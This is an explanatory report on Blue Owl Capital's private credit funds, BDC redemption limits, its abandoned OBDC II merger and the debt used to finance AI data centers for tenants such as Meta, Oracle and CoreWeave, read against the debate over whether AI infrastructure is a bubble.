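# Blue Owl Capital, private credit and the debate over an AI infrastructure bubble

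## What Blue Owl does and how private credit works

Blue Owl Capital is an American asset manager based in New York. It raises money from pension funds, insurers and individuals and invests it mostly outside the public stock and bond markets, in loans to companies, real estate and minority stakes in other investment firms. Its shares trade on the New York Stock Exchange under the symbol OWL. Some of its funds own data centers, the buildings full of servers where technology companies train and run AI models. On a call with analysts in April 2026, co-chief executive Marc Lipschultz said the firm had taken part in four data-center projects of more than $10 billion each in less than 18 months (Blue Owl Capital, *1Q 2026 Earnings*, transcript, 2026).

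During the same period, investors in some of Blue Owl's loan funds also asked for more money back than the funds would pay out, and the firm's shares (OWL) lost nearly half their value in the year to April 2026. Critics of the AI boom concluded that if a firm so heavily involved in financing data centers was in trouble, the debt behind them must be fragile.

Commercial Observer's *Once Down, Blue Owl Finds Its Wings Again* includes both critics and defenders of the firm. Ed Zitron, a writer and AI skeptic, calls Blue Owl the "loosest lender in the universe." Logan Burke, who campaigns against data-center expansion, thinks private credit lets the firm make bets that banks can't. Shlomo Chopp, managing partner of Case Equity Partners, thinks critics have singled Blue Owl out unfairly, since other lenders offer similar rates and leverage, but he also complains that investors don't know what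 their money is in. Blue Owl replies that it finances buildings that are already leased, mainly to tenants with investment-grade credit ratings.

How much Blue Owl's troubles reveal about data-center debt depends on which funds were affected and what they own. The withdrawals were from funds that lend to ordinary companies. According to Commercial Observer, investors feared that AI would replace the software firms among the borrowers, which is close to the opposite of fearing that AI is a bubble.

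### Why private credit grew

Private credit is lending by investment funds rather than by banks or the public bond market. The typical borrower is a mid-sized company that doesn't issue high-grade bonds. Often it is owned by a private equity firm that bought it partly with borrowed money. The fund negotiates terms directly with the borrower and usually keeps the loan until it comes due, so the loan has no daily market price.

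Axios' *Blue Owl hoots and private credit hollers* traces the growth to the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis, when banks retreated from this lending and funds took it over. Lipschultz argued in Blue Owl Capital's *3Q 2025 Earnings* (2025) that borrowers also come for certainty of funding, large loans and tailored terms. Investors come for the interest. On the same call, he said Blue Owl's direct loans were expected to return a high single-digit percentage before any boost from borrowing by the fund, compared with 6% to 7% for risky corporate loans and bonds that trade. Part of that gap, called the illiquidity premium, compensates investors for holding something they cannot quickly sell.

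Private credit funds traditionally take investors' money for long, fixed periods and put it into loans of similar length. In theory, as Bloomberg's *Blue Owl’s Woes Expose Private Credit Risks for Retail Investors* (2026) puts it, withdrawals therefore never force a fund to sell loans at a discount. This design suited pension funds and insurers well enough, but about five years ago managers also began courting individuals, who are more likely to want their money back early. By October 2025 Blue Owl Capital had more than 160,000 individual investors and had raised over $16 billion through wealth managers in twelve months, more than double its pace two years earlier.

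Axios points out that the government does not insure these people's money as it does bank deposits. The lending firms also cannot borrow from the Federal Reserve's discount window, as banks can in an emergency. The business has not been through a prolonged economic slowdown since it began to grow.

### BDCs and the way out of them

Blue Owl sells much of its corporate lending to investors through business development companies, or BDCs. A BDC is a fund regulated under the Investment Company Act of 1940 that lends mainly to mid-sized private companies and pays out most of its income, which earns it favorable tax treatment. An outside manager usually picks the loans and charges a fee. KBRA, a credit-rating agency, describes this arrangement for Blue Owl Capital Corporation, or OBDC, in its *Blue Owl Capital Corporation Surveillance Report* (2025). OBDC is a Maryland corporation formed in 2015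 and listed separately in New York, and its manager is an indirect subsidiary of Blue Owl Capital Inc., which trades as OWL. Despite the similar names, OBDC stock is a stake in the fund that holds the loans, while OWL stock is a stake in the manager's parent company.

The basic measure of a BDC is its net asset value (NAV), which is the value of its loans and other assets minus its debts, usually given per share. Because the loans seldom trade, NAV is based on the fund's own estimate of their value.

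An investor who wants to leave a listed BDC such as OBDC sells the shares to someone else on the exchange. The fund pays nothing and keeps its loans, and the seller gets the market price, which can be well below NAV. On Blue Owl's April 2026 call, Evercore ISI analyst Glenn Schorr said public BDCs were trading at big discounts.

A non-traded BDC isn't listed on an exchange, so its investors can usually leave only through a tender offer, in which the fund buys back a limited number of shares at about NAV, commonly 5% of the total each quarter. When a non-traded BDC is in distress, investors may have to wait to get out, while those in a listed BDC can sell, but at a low price. Blue Owl has two large non-traded BDCs, Blue Owl Credit Income Corp. (OCIC), a general lender, and Blue Owl Technology Income Corp. (OTIC), which lends to technology companies. A plan to merge a smaller one, OBDC II,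 into OBDC fell through.

An invented fund shows why the limit exists. It sells 10 million shares at $10 each, borrows another $100 million, and lends out the whole $200 million. Its NAV is $200 million minus $100 million, or $10 a share. The loans fall due evenly over five years, so borrowers repay $10 million a quarter. (Interest and fees can stay out of the picture.)

If the holders of 5% of the shares want to cash out, the fund owes them $5 million. It pays them from that quarter's loan repayments and lends out the rest again, leaving the remaining investors no worse off.

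If the holders of 28% of the shares want to leave, the fund still pays only $5 million under the limit. Each of them gets about 18 cents for every dollar requested and has to apply again next quarter for the rest. Without the limit, the fund needs $28 million and has $10 million in cash, so it must sell loans to raise the other $18 million. A buyer who knows the fund is in a hurry might pay only 90 cents on the dollar, and the fund would then have to sell $20 million of loans. It would be left with $170 million of loans, the same $100 million of debt and 7.2 million shares, so NAV would drop to $9.72 a share. The people who left would have received $10 a share, which gives anyone who expects a rush of withdrawals a reason to leave first.

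If all the shareholders ask for their money back at once, the fund sells its remaining $190 million of loans for $171 million, adds the $10 million of repayments, and pays off the $100 million it owes its lenders. That leaves $81 million for shareholders, whose stake was worth $100 million the day before. Because the fund had borrowed, a 10% discount on the loans becomes a 19% loss for shareholders, even though no borrower has missed a payment.

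The limit prevents a fire sale by making investors wait for their money. Alan Kirshenbaum, Blue Owl's chief financial officer, said on the April call that financial advisers want the funds to keep the 5% limit, because investors who stay then continue to earn the illiquidity premium. Axios considers the risk of a bank-style run minimal where such limits apply. The limit causes problems for investors who thought the quarterly offer gave them a right to withdraw their money.

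OCIC works like the invented fund, but on a much larger scale. Its NAV was about $19.8 billion at the end of 2025, according to Blue Owl Capital's *Form 10-Q* (2026). Kirshenbaum said that in the first quarter of 2026 its borrowers repaid almost $3 billion while redemptions came to $1 billion, and he described the fund as three times covered. The arithmetic is right, but $1 billion is about 5% of NAV, which is the limit, and investors had asked for a good deal more. The coverage is therefore good evidence that OCIC can keep paying 5% a quarter, but much weaker evidence about what would happen without the limit.

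### The company

Blue Owl was formed in May 2021, when Owl Rock and Dyal Capital combined and went public through a merger with Altimar Acquisition Corporation, a listed shell company. According to Blue Owl Capital's *Form 10-K* for 2025, Doug Ostrover, Lipschultz and Craig Packer founded Owl Rock in 2016 to lend to mid-sized companies, and Michael Rees founded Dyal in 2010 to supply capital to other private investment managers. Blue Owl then made a series of acquisitions, including Oak Street, a real estate investor, in December 2021. In January 2025 it bought the business of IPI Partners, which managed data-center funds, adding $14.2 billion to its assets under management.

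Those assets came to $319 billion on June 30, 2026, according to Blue Owl's second-quarter results (Blue Owl Capital, 2026). The figure includes the NAV of its funds, the money they have borrowed, their undrawn credit lines, and the money investors have committed but not yet paid in. By this measure, OCIC has $44.2 billion in assets, more than twice its NAV.

Blue Owl managed $314.9 billion across three businesses at the end of March 2026. Credit was the largest at $159.2 billion, of which $115.1 billion was direct lending, the business of the BDCs. Real assets made up $85.1 billion and consisted of buildings on long leases to single tenants, real estate loans, and data centers, which the firm classes as "digital infrastructure." The remaining $70.6 billion was in what it calls GP Strategic Capital, mostly minority stakes in other private investment firms. Direct lending was the firm's original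 business, but its share of assets had fallen from nearly half to about 35% in two years, Lipschultz said on the second-quarter call (Blue Owl Capital, 2026), and real assets had reached nearly 30%.

### The manager, the loan funds and the data-center funds

Commentary on Blue Owl often does not distinguish between the management company, the business development companies (BDCs) and the funds that own data centers. Investors in each are exposed to different losses.

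Blue Owl Capital, the management company that trades as OWL, earns nearly all its revenue from fees. In the first quarter of 2026, management and other fees made up $747.7 million of its $753.8 million in revenue. It generally charges its BDCs a fee on total assets other than cash, including assets bought with borrowed money. It also takes a share of their net investment income above a set threshold. That share came to $138 million that quarter, and Blue Owl does not have to return it if a loan later goes bad.

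If one $10 million loan in the same invented fund becomes worthless, the fund's shareholders lose $10 million, a tenth of their NAV. A manager charging 1% of assets a year loses $100,000 in annual fees. So a bad loan hurts OWL's shareholders only slightly at first. Withdrawals and a shortage of new money hurt them more, because fees depend on the amount of assets managed. Insiders have more at stake than fees. In March 2026, about $6.2 billion of the assets under management belonged to the firm, its executives and other employees, although $2.9 billion of that was their accrued share of investment profits.

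Blue Owl responds to worries about its fees by saying that investors cannot easily withdraw their money. About 85% of its management fees in 2025 came from what it calls "Permanent Capital," meaning funds with an indefinite life and no fixed date for returning investors' money. The definition can include funds that periodically offer to buy back shares, so it uses "permanent" loosely. A fund that buys back 5% of its shares every quarter and sells no new ones shrinks slowly, but is more than 18% smaller after a year.

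The BDCs' losses come from corporate loans. If a borrower's business shrinks in value, its owners, usually a private equity firm, lose money first. The BDC loses money only after the owners' stake is gone, and the banks and bondholders who lent to the BDC lose money only after its shareholders. In April 2026, Blue Owl Capital said its direct loans averaged a little over 40% of the borrowers' value. At that level, a company worth $100 million would owe about $42 million, and its value could fall by more than half before the lenders lost principal. This gives lenders substantial protection if the valuation is right, but the valuation is an estimate, and such estimates had been falling for software companies. Lipschultz expected lenders to take over some of these companies. He said the funds had recovered an average of 80 cents per dollar of principal in Blue Owl's past problem cases, not counting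 interest already collected.

Investors in the data-center funds are owners, like the private equity firms whose companies borrow from a BDC. If a building turns out to be worth less than it cost, or a tenant leaves and nobody will pay the same rent, they lose money before the project's lenders do. By the end of 2025, according to Blue Owl Capital, Digital Infrastructure Funds II and III had invested about $7.8 billion but paid out only $28 million. The funds estimated that their remaining holdings were worth $9.8 billion. Fund I, which dates from 2016, has a better-tested record because it finished selling its holdings in 2025, returning 1.69 times its investors' money after fees. However, it bought its data centers well before the AI boom and sold them during it.

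The businesses overlap somewhat. The real estate funds that buy buildings on long leases also own data centers, and in 2026 the firm was raising money for a new data-center lending strategy. Since late 2025 it has also sold individuals a non-traded data-center fund called ODIT, so the question of early withdrawals applies to this part of the firm too.

Still, investors withdrawing from OCIC have no claim on buildings owned by Digital Infrastructure Fund III. Trouble in the loan funds could reach the data centers if frightened investors stopped giving Blue Owl any new money, but that had not happened by mid-2026. About 60% of the equity Blue Owl raised in the second quarter went into real assets, and Kirshenbaum reported no increase in withdrawals from the firm's other open-ended funds.

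## How borrowed money pays for AI data centers

Blue Owl's data-center funds put up only a small part of a project's cost. Most of the money comes from lenders, who look first at the company that will rent the building. Clifford Chance, a law firm that has advised on several of these deals, describes the usual sequence in *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026). A bank or private credit fund lends the money for construction. Once the building is finished and leased, the owner sells long-term bonds to repay the loan.

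Rating agencies judge the bonds mainly by the tenant's credit and any guarantee from its parent company. They give little or no weight to lease renewals the tenant can refuse, so a 15-year lease supports about 15 years of debt and a four-year lease very little. Yet investors bought $27.3 billion of bonds due in 2049 to finance a Meta campus whose leases run four years.

### Meta's Hyperion campus

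Hyperion is a group of data centers under construction in Richland Parish, Louisiana, with a planned capacity of about 2 gigawatts. In October 2025 Meta handed the land and the unfinished buildings to a joint venture owned 80% by funds managed by Blue Owl and 20% by Meta. According to Meta (2025), each side will pay its share of about $27 billion in development costs, which cover the buildings, power, cooling and network connections but not the chips.

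Blue Owl's funds hold their 80% stake through Beignet Investor LLC, a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), which is a separate company set up to own one project and borrow against it. Beignet issued the bonds. *Louisiana Data Centers* (2026), a report from the consumer advocacy group Alliance for Affordable Energy, charts where the rent goes. A Meta subsidiary pays the company that owns the campus, which covers its costs and passes the rest to the joint venture. Beignet collects 80% of that, pays the bondholders, and passes what is left to Blue Owl's funds.

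The bond manager Pimco took about $18 billion of the bonds. They pay 6.581% interest a year, and Beignet repays them gradually, according to MTS's *Hyperion SPV ($27.3B), Annotated* (2026), a digest of reporting on the deal. S&P rated them A+, well within investment grade. Within days their price rose from 100 to more than 110 cents on the dollar, giving Pimco a paper profit of roughly $2 billion, according to The Real Deal's *Pimco rakes in $2B windfall on Meta's data center debt* (2025). Beignet had evidently offered more interest than it needed to, and the rent has to cover it.

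### How thin the equity is

InforCapital's *PIMCO pockets $2bn from Meta’s $27bn Hyperion debt* reports that Hyperion's funding consists of $27 billion of debt and about $2.5 billion of equity. Meta announced a cash contribution of about $7 billion from Blue Owl's funds to the joint venture, which seems to contradict those figures.

The two accounts are consistent if much of the $7 billion was borrowed. Meta said that debt would supply part of the capital Blue Owl raised, and the vehicle that holds Blue Owl's stake is also the borrower. Blue Owl's 80% share of the $27 billion project is $21.6 billion, so a vehicle that had already borrowed $27.3 billion had little need for another $7 billion of equity. The $7 billion is also more than the $5.6 billion of equity that Blue Owl reportedly put into all its data centers in 2025, although the $5.6 billion is a minimum.

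The bonds alone exceed Blue Owl's share of the construction costs by $5.7 billion. Interest probably explains most of the gap. Meta disclosed in its filing for the first quarter of 2026 that the leases begin in 2029, so Beignet must pay about $1.8 billion a year in interest on the bonds for more than three years before any rent arrives.

Meta also received about $3 billion from the joint venture at the start, apparently as payment for work it had already done. If 80% of the venture was worth $7 billion, Meta's 20% stake was worth $1.75 billion. Meta valued that stake at $1.83 billion at the end of 2025.

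With $2.5 billion of equity and $27.3 billion of debt, Beignet would lose all its equity if the value of what it paid for fell by 8.4%. If the whole $7 billion were equity, it would take a fall of about 20%. The 8.4% figure overstates the margin, because it counts the interest paid during construction as part of the campus's value. If the campus sold for what it cost to build, Blue Owl's 80% would bring in $21.6 billion, less than the original amount of the bonds.

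Blue Owl's other projects appear to carry about as much debt proportionally. In 2025 the firm made at least $5.6 billion of equity investments in data centers and raised $64 billion of debt for them, according to internal figures obtained by The Information. Its equity was 8% of the total. Partners such as Meta also put in equity, so the projects' overall equity share is somewhat higher.

### Meta's guarantee

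Lenders would not offer those terms against the building alone. Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reports that a special guarantee from Meta made "all the difference" in the bidding among lenders.

Meta can renew each four-year lease up to a total of 20 years, and can first leave in 2033. In exchange, it gave the joint venture a residual value guarantee. This applies if Meta ends a lease or declines to renew it, and certain other conditions are met. If the property is then worth less than a set threshold, Meta pays the difference. The thresholds start at about $28 billion in total and decline over time.

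Suppose that in 2033 the threshold is $25 billion, Beignet owes $23 billion, and demand for data centers has collapsed, so the campus would sell for only $15 billion. (These numbers are invented, and for simplicity the bondholders are first in line for all the money.) Under the guarantee, Meta pays the $10 billion difference between the threshold and the sale price, which lets the bondholders recover everything they are owed and leaves the owners $2 billion. Without the guarantee, the bondholders would lose $8 billion and the owners would get nothing.

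Meta bears most of the risk that AI data centers lose their value. In its own filing, Meta puts its maximum exposure at $45.99 billion, made up of its stake, the first four years of rent, its remaining construction payments and the full guarantee. The Alliance for Affordable Energy instead writes that the deal shifts most of the economic risk to Blue Owl and its investors, and that Meta could leave in 2033 without substantial financial penalties.

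The guarantee covers the first 16 years of operation, up to about 2045, while the last bonds fall due in 2049. A tenant that renews every four years makes its final decision at year 16 and then owes rent until year 20, which makes the gap less important. Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan found that the guarantee stays above the outstanding debt throughout, according to MTS. The full schedule and the "other conditions" aren't public.

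The bondholders' main remaining risk is that Meta itself can't pay, which looks unlikely for now. Meta's net income in the first quarter of 2026 was $26.8 billion, nearly the size of the bond issue, and about 98% of its revenue came from advertising. Louisiana's electricity customers have less protection, since the residual value guarantee pays the joint venture and not the local utility, Entergy. Meta's agreement with Entergy to pay for three new gas plants lasts 15 years, and the Alliance fears that customers would have to cover unpaid costs if Meta left early.

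### Why the debt isn't on Meta's balance sheet

American accounting rules require a company to include an entity like this one in its own accounts if the company has the power to direct the activities that most affect the entity's economic performance and has a significant share of its gains or losses. Meta manages the construction, will manage the property and is the only tenant. But it argued that decisions about finding new tenants and selling buildings matter most, and that it doesn't control them. It left the venture's debt out of its accounts.

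Because the leases are short, Meta has committed to pay $12.31 billion for the initial terms, far less than 20 years of rent. Meta considers it unlikely that it will have to pay under the guarantee and has recorded no liability for it.

Meta's auditor, EY, accepted this treatment but listed it as a critical audit matter, a label for judgments that were especially hard to audit. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026), an opinion piece in a capital-markets magazine, calls that a "bright red flag" and asks how a debt can be off the balance sheet when Meta is so clearly at risk. Deep Quarry's *Beyond the hype* replies that auditors mostly use the label for complicated estimates and that nothing in the auditing standard links it with questionable accounting. Deep Quarry is right about the label, but IFR has a point about the economics, since anyone who reads only Meta's balance sheet, and not the notes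 to the accounts, will miss a commitment that could cost the company tens of billions of dollars.

IFR also doubted that other companies could use the structure as a template, though Meta itself used it again within months. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *BlackRock raises $12bn for Meta's El Paso data centre* that BlackRock led a $12 billion debt sale in July 2026 for a Meta data center in El Paso, Texas, with BlackRock owning 80%. Investors were still willing to lend, but they wanted a higher return. A set of BlackRock bonds that month yielded about 0.4 percentage points more at launch than Beignet's, according to Advisor Perspectives' *BlackRock Dodges AI Bond-Trading Flop After Offering Junk Yields* (2026).

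### Oracle in Abilene and Michigan

Blue Owl's other large tenant, Oracle, is less creditworthy than Meta. Oracle rents data centers, fills them with chips and sells the computing power to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Blue Owl typically sets up a special-purpose vehicle (SPV) that owns the building and leases it to Oracle, according to the Financial Times, as quoted by Michigan Public (2025).

The best-known example is a data center project in Abilene, Texas, that is part of OpenAI's Stargate program. The developer Crusoe builds the site, Blue Owl helps finance it, Oracle is the tenant and OpenAI uses the computers. The Alliance gives the project's cost as $3.4 billion in one place and $14 billion in another. The smaller number matches the cost of the first phase, which the partners announced in 2024 before enlarging the project.

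Oracle planned a similar campus of about 1 gigawatt in Saline Township, Michigan. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Blue Owl would not fund it. A source quoted in Business Recorder's *Oracle data center plan hit as Blue Owl walks* (2025) said that talks had broken down, partly because Blue Owl thought the leases less favorable. Oracle instead said in Bloomberg's *Oracle Says Blue Owl Not in Michigan Deal, Talks on Track* (2025) that its developer, Related Digital, had picked the best equity partner from a competitive group and that this "was not Blue Owl." Oracle's shares fell nearly 4% that morning.

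Both accounts could be true, since a firm that dislikes the leases will make a lower offer and may lose to a more eager rival. Investors wrongly took the news as a sign that money for Oracle's data centers was running out. In April 2026 Related Digital and Blackstone, another large asset manager, announced $16 billion of financing, with equity from both firms and debt led by Pimco (Blackstone's *Related Digital Announces Financing for $16 Billion Oracle Data Center Project* (2026)). The deal closed on April 30.

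Lenders charged more for the Michigan project than for Hyperion. Its $14 billion of bonds pay 7.5% and are due in 2045, according to Paul Hastings (2026), a law firm on the deal. That leaves about $2 billion of equity, which a 12.5% fall in the project's value would wipe out. KBRA (2026) gave the bonds a preliminary rating of BBB, near the bottom of investment grade. Oracle guarantees the leases, must start paying rent on a fixed date even if construction is late, and can't easily leave them. The rent should repay the bonds without a lease renewal. But KBRA expects income to average only $1.13 for every dollar due to bondholders, so even a modest shortfall in rent would be a problem.

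### CoreWeave and the Lancaster site

Like Oracle, CoreWeave rents out computing power, but it is much younger and its credit rating is below investment grade. Blue Owl is financing a data center for it in Lancaster, Pennsylvania. In February 2026 Business Insider reported that Blue Owl had trouble raising money for the $4 billion project. Blue Owl told The Information that it had considered outside funding but hadn't needed it, and that the site was "fully funded, on time and on budget."

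That reply doesn't rule out that lenders turned the project down. If Blue Owl's own funds paid for it instead, Lancaster would have less debt than planned, but more of the funds' investors' money would depend on one risky tenant.

A later deal shows lenders' terms more clearly. In September 2026, a Blue Owl affiliate and its partners sold $1.1 billion of five-year bonds for a different CoreWeave site, near Richmond, Virginia. The bonds yielded 9.25%, about 2.7 percentage points above the average for bonds with the same rating, according to *AI算力融资正被重新定价*, a Chinese-language article by 赵 (Zhao) based on Bloomberg's reporting. CoreWeave has signed a 15-year contract worth $2.94 billion, or about $196 million a year, nearly twice the annual interest. But the site won't open until 2027 and 2028, so rent can't repay the bonds by the time they fall due in 2031, and the owners will have to refinance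 or sell.

| Site | Tenant | Bonds | Cost of borrowing | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | $27.3 billion, October 2025 | 6.58% | A+ |
| Saline Township, Michigan (no Blue Owl equity) | Oracle | $14 billion, April 2026 | 7.5% | BBB (preliminary) |
| Near Richmond, Virginia | CoreWeave | $1.1 billion, September 2026 | 9.25% | BB- |

The bonds differ in length and issue date, so the tenant doesn't explain the whole difference in borrowing cost. Still, the ranking is what one would expect if lenders were mainly judging the tenant. In a bubble, lenders tend to stop distinguishing between good and bad credit risks, and such lenders would not have charged CoreWeave's landlord so much more than Meta's.

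### Circular financing

A tenant's ability to pay rent depends on its income, some of which comes from companies that profit from the building boom. In vendor financing, a seller lends to or invests in a customer, who then buys the seller's product. In circular financing, money passes through a chain of investments and purchases back to a company that supplied it.

One such loop starts with Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI. In September 2025 it announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, and in February 2026 it agreed to invest $30 billion. Vontobel's *AI investment boom hits the bond market* describes OpenAI's contract to buy $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over five years. Oracle needs Nvidia's chips to supply that computing power, so some of Nvidia's investment can return to Nvidia as revenue.

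Critics compare this with the telecom boom of the late 1990s, when equipment makers such as Lucent sold to new telephone companies and lent them the money for the purchases. Sales looked excellent until customers like Winstar went bankrupt in 2001, and Lucent lost both the loans and future orders. Nvidia runs a similar risk with OpenAI, although it bought shares in the company rather than lending it money.

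Defenders reply that people are using what these companies sell. CoreWeave's revenue more than doubled in a year to $2.58 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and its customers had signed contracts for another $104 billion. Most of these data centers have tenants before they open, whereas telecom companies laid a great deal of cable before anyone had ordered capacity on it. These commitments are good evidence that the buildings won't stand empty, but weaker evidence that OpenAI can pay what it has promised. The Oracle contract averages $60 billion a year, so Nvidia's $30 billion would cover six months of it. OpenAI has to get the rest from its customers and other investors.

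Blue Owl is a landlord in this loop. In Abilene, OpenAI pays Oracle for computing power, and Oracle pays rent to the vehicle that owns the building. Blue Owl sells no chips, so its investment isn't vendor financing, and Oracle owes the rent whether or not OpenAI pays. But if OpenAI failed, Oracle would still owe rent on buildings it had leased largely for that one customer, on top of debts that were already almost $133 billion in early 2026, according to IFR. Hyperion is outside the loop because Meta pays the rent from its advertising revenue.

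Lending against chips is closer to vendor financing than owning a building is, because the borrowed money goes straight to the chip maker, but it is vendor financing only if the chip maker supplies the money or guarantees the loan. CoreWeave borrows this way, with its customers' contracts as part of the security. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) points out in *CoreWeave* that a customer like Meta has to pay only if CoreWeave delivers. A lender can therefore lose money even if the customer is rich. Chips also lose value much faster than buildings do.

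### Borrowing in the second half of 2026

Blue Owl's data-center business kept borrowing despite the firm's troubles elsewhere. In July 2026 its developer, Stack, was seeking a loan of about $5.9 billion, months after a $2.1 billion deal, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Blue Owl’s Stack seeks a $5.9bn loan* (Stanciuc, 2026). Stack is also working on three sites in Louisiana for Amazon.

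Blue Owl also funds other developers. In June it provided $975 million for a fully leased data center in northern Virginia (Pascus, 2026, *Blue Owl Capital Provides $975M for Northern Virginia Data Center*). According to the Alliance, private wealth clients supplied about 55% of the money in ODIT, Blue Owl's non-traded data-center fund. The Alliance also names ODIT among the likely owners of Blue Owl's stake in Hyperion.

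In November Blue Owl bought a 54-megawatt data center in the same part of Virginia for $780 million. Citibank and Wells Fargo lent $513 million of that, according to *Blue Owl Acquires Northern Virginia Data Center for $780M* (Cornfield, 2026). Two days later, *Blue Owl Preps $513M CMBS Data Center Deal* (Coen, 2026) reported plans for the same amount of commercial mortgage-backed securities, which are bonds repaid from property loans.

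The debt is only 66% of the building's price, even though the building is new and Amazon has leased it. The building could lose about a third of its value before the lenders lost any principal. Hyperion's lenders accepted protection against a fall of only 8% because they were relying on Meta's guarantee.

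## The abandoned fund merger and the withdrawals that followed

On November 5, 2025, Blue Owl announced a plan to merge OBDC II, one of its smaller non-traded BDCs, into OBDC, which trades in New York and is about ten times as large. The same Blue Owl subsidiary managed both funds. About 98% of OBDC II's $1.7 billion of investments were in companies or loans that OBDC also held, as Mari Nicholson reported in *Blue Owl to Merge BDCs in $1.7 Billion Stock-for-Stock Deal*.

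The merger needed approval from OBDC II's shareholders and was due to close in early 2026. Until then, OBDC II would hold no tender offers, so its investors could not redeem their shares.

OBDC was to pay in its own shares. If they were trading at or below NAV, OBDC II's investors would receive OBDC shares with the same total NAV as the shares they gave up. If they were trading above NAV, the formula would use the market price instead, and the investors would receive fewer OBDC shares.

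### How an exchange at NAV could cost 20%

In the merger, OBDC II's investors would have borne the full discount on OBDC's shares but would not have gained from a premium. Suppose an investor owned OBDC II shares with a NAV of $100. In an ordinary tender offer, the fund would buy them for about $100. In the merger, the investor would get OBDC shares with the same NAV, but they would sell for only about $80 because OBDC was trading about 20% below NAV. If OBDC had been trading 10% above NAV, the investor would have received shares with a market value of $100 and a NAV of about $91.

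The $20 loss was the difference between the funds' own estimate of the loans' value, $100, and what buyers on the stock exchange would pay for the shares. It did not require any borrower to default. The investor would still have had a claim on the loans and could have kept the shares and collected the dividends.

OBDC's market price was still evidence about OBDC II's value, because the two portfolios were almost the same. Investors who would pay only $80 for $100 of OBDC's NAV presumably had similar doubts about OBDC II's. Because BDCs borrow, a 20% discount on the shares implies a smaller discount on the loans, perhaps 10%. If those buyers were right, OBDC II had been overpaying the investors who left through its tender offers, at the expense of those who stayed.

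Critics objected that people had bought a fund that offered to buy them out at NAV, and that Blue Owl was now ending those buyouts and leaving them to sell for less. Jonathan Lamm, OBDC's chief financial officer, conceded to the Financial Times that investors could take a "potential haircut," which he blamed on worsening sentiment toward private credit, according to a complaint posted by Rosen Law Firm (2025). Lamm also acknowledged that OBDC II might have to limit redemptions if shareholders rejected the merger, according to Robbins Geller, a law firm that represents shareholders.

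Management's main argument was that investors can sell a listed share on any trading day, with no quarterly limit. That helps investors who need the money, and those who could wait might have seen the discount narrow. Blue Owl also promised lower costs, but the expected saving of $5 million in the first year was less than 0.03% of the combined $18.9 billion portfolio.

The merger would have helped Blue Owl too. Investors withdrew about $60 million, or 6% of NAV, from OBDC II in the third quarter of 2025, nearly double the earlier rate, according to a shareholder lawsuit described in InvestmentNews' *Shareholders sue Blue Owl Capital over alleged hidden redemption surge*. After the merger, anyone leaving would have sold their shares on the exchange, and Blue Owl would have kept its fees.

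Blue Owl dropped the plan after two weeks. On November 19 Blue Owl Capital Corporation (2025) cited market conditions, noted that OBDC II had met every tender request in full since 2017, and planned to reopen tenders in the first quarter of 2026 if the board approved. The 20% figure followed directly from the exchange formula and OBDC's share price at the time, though Bank of America analysts later blamed "misinformation" for the cancellation. Later in November Blue Owl said it was considering reviving the merger, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *Blue Owl shareholders file lawsuit over alleged disclosure failures* (2026).

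### The February loan sale

OBDC II never reopened its tenders. On February 18, 2026, Blue Owl (2026) announced that three of its BDCs were selling $1.4 billion of loans: $600 million from OBDC II and $400 million each from OBDC and OTIC. The price was 99.7% of par (face value), which matched the funds' own valuations.

The buyers were the insurer Kuvare and three large public pension managers from California, Ontario and British Columbia, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Owl Sold Loans to Pensions, Own Insurance Asset Manager* (2026). Blue Owl had bought Kuvare's asset-management unit in 2024, invested $250 million in Kuvare and managed assets for it. Barclays analysts worried that if such sales became common, they would tie private lenders and insurers more closely together and make risk harder to track, according to Financial Planning's *Blue Owl anxiety rattles $1.8T private credit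 market*.

A friendly buyer might also overpay to make the seller's valuations look sound. Craig Packer, who runs the BDCs, told investors that all four buyers had done their own research, paid the same price and received no special guarantees (Bloomberg Law's *Blue Owl Tells Investors Its Loan Sale Had No Hidden Incentives* (2026)). Each buyer took roughly the same amount, so the pension managers bought about three quarters of the loans. They had no apparent reason to overpay.

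The sale is therefore good evidence that the loans sold were worth what the funds had estimated, but weaker evidence about the loans the funds kept, because Blue Owl chose what to sell. OBDC sold parts of the loans it had made to 74 of the 234 companies in its portfolio, according to Blue Owl Capital Corporation (2026). A package priced at 99.7% of face value can't have included many troubled loans. Internet software and services made up only 13% of the package, while software accounted for 64% of OTIC's holdings, as Nicholson reported in *Blue Owl BDCs Hit by $4.7B in Redemption Requests as Demand Eases*.

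OBDC II's $600 million included money it had promised to borrowers but not yet lent, so KBRA (2026) expected it to receive about $538 million after fees. The fund planned to use about $287 million of its proceeds to repay debt, according to Nicholson's *Blue Owl Sells $1.4B in Loans, Halts OBDC II Redemptions*. That would leave roughly $250 million to put toward paying all shareholders up to $2.35 a share, or about 30% of NAV, by March 31.

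At the same time, OBDC II permanently ended its quarterly tenders. The board intended to make further quarterly payments to all investors from loan repayments, earnings or more asset sales, but did not commit to any amounts. The fund also ended its dividend reinvestment plan and cut its main credit line from $225 million to $75 million. These look like steps toward a slow wind-down, although Blue Owl said the remaining portfolio had "strong earnings potential."

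### Whether Blue Owl "gated" the fund

Gating a fund means stopping its investors from withdrawing money. Bloomberg reported that Blue Owl had "permanently shut the gates," and Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, accused the firm of "suddenly blocking investors." Blue Owl replied that it was returning six times as much money as a 5% tender would have, and to all shareholders instead of only those who asked.

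The sixfold figure is right for the fund as a whole, but for an investor who wanted to leave, the comparison depends on how many others also wanted to leave. The table shows what an investor asking to redeem $100 would have received under a 5% tender. The February plan paid about $30 regardless of how many others asked to redeem.

| Shares asking to leave | Paid on a $100 request |
|---|---|
| 5% or less | $100 |
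| 6% (OBDC II, third quarter of 2025) | $83 |
| 16.7% | $30 |
| 21.9% (OCIC, first quarter of 2026) | $23 |
| 40.7% (OTIC, first quarter of 2026) | $12 |

For investors who wanted to leave, the February plan paid more than a tender offer would have if holders of more than a sixth of the shares had asked to cash out. Requests could easily have passed that level after months without a tender and a widely criticized merger. Blue Owl was probably right that investors would get more money sooner, at least from the first payment. Financial Planning reports that Bank of America's analysts also rejected the word "gated," and 9fin, a credit news service, argued that OBDC II was returning capital faster than a typical BDC.

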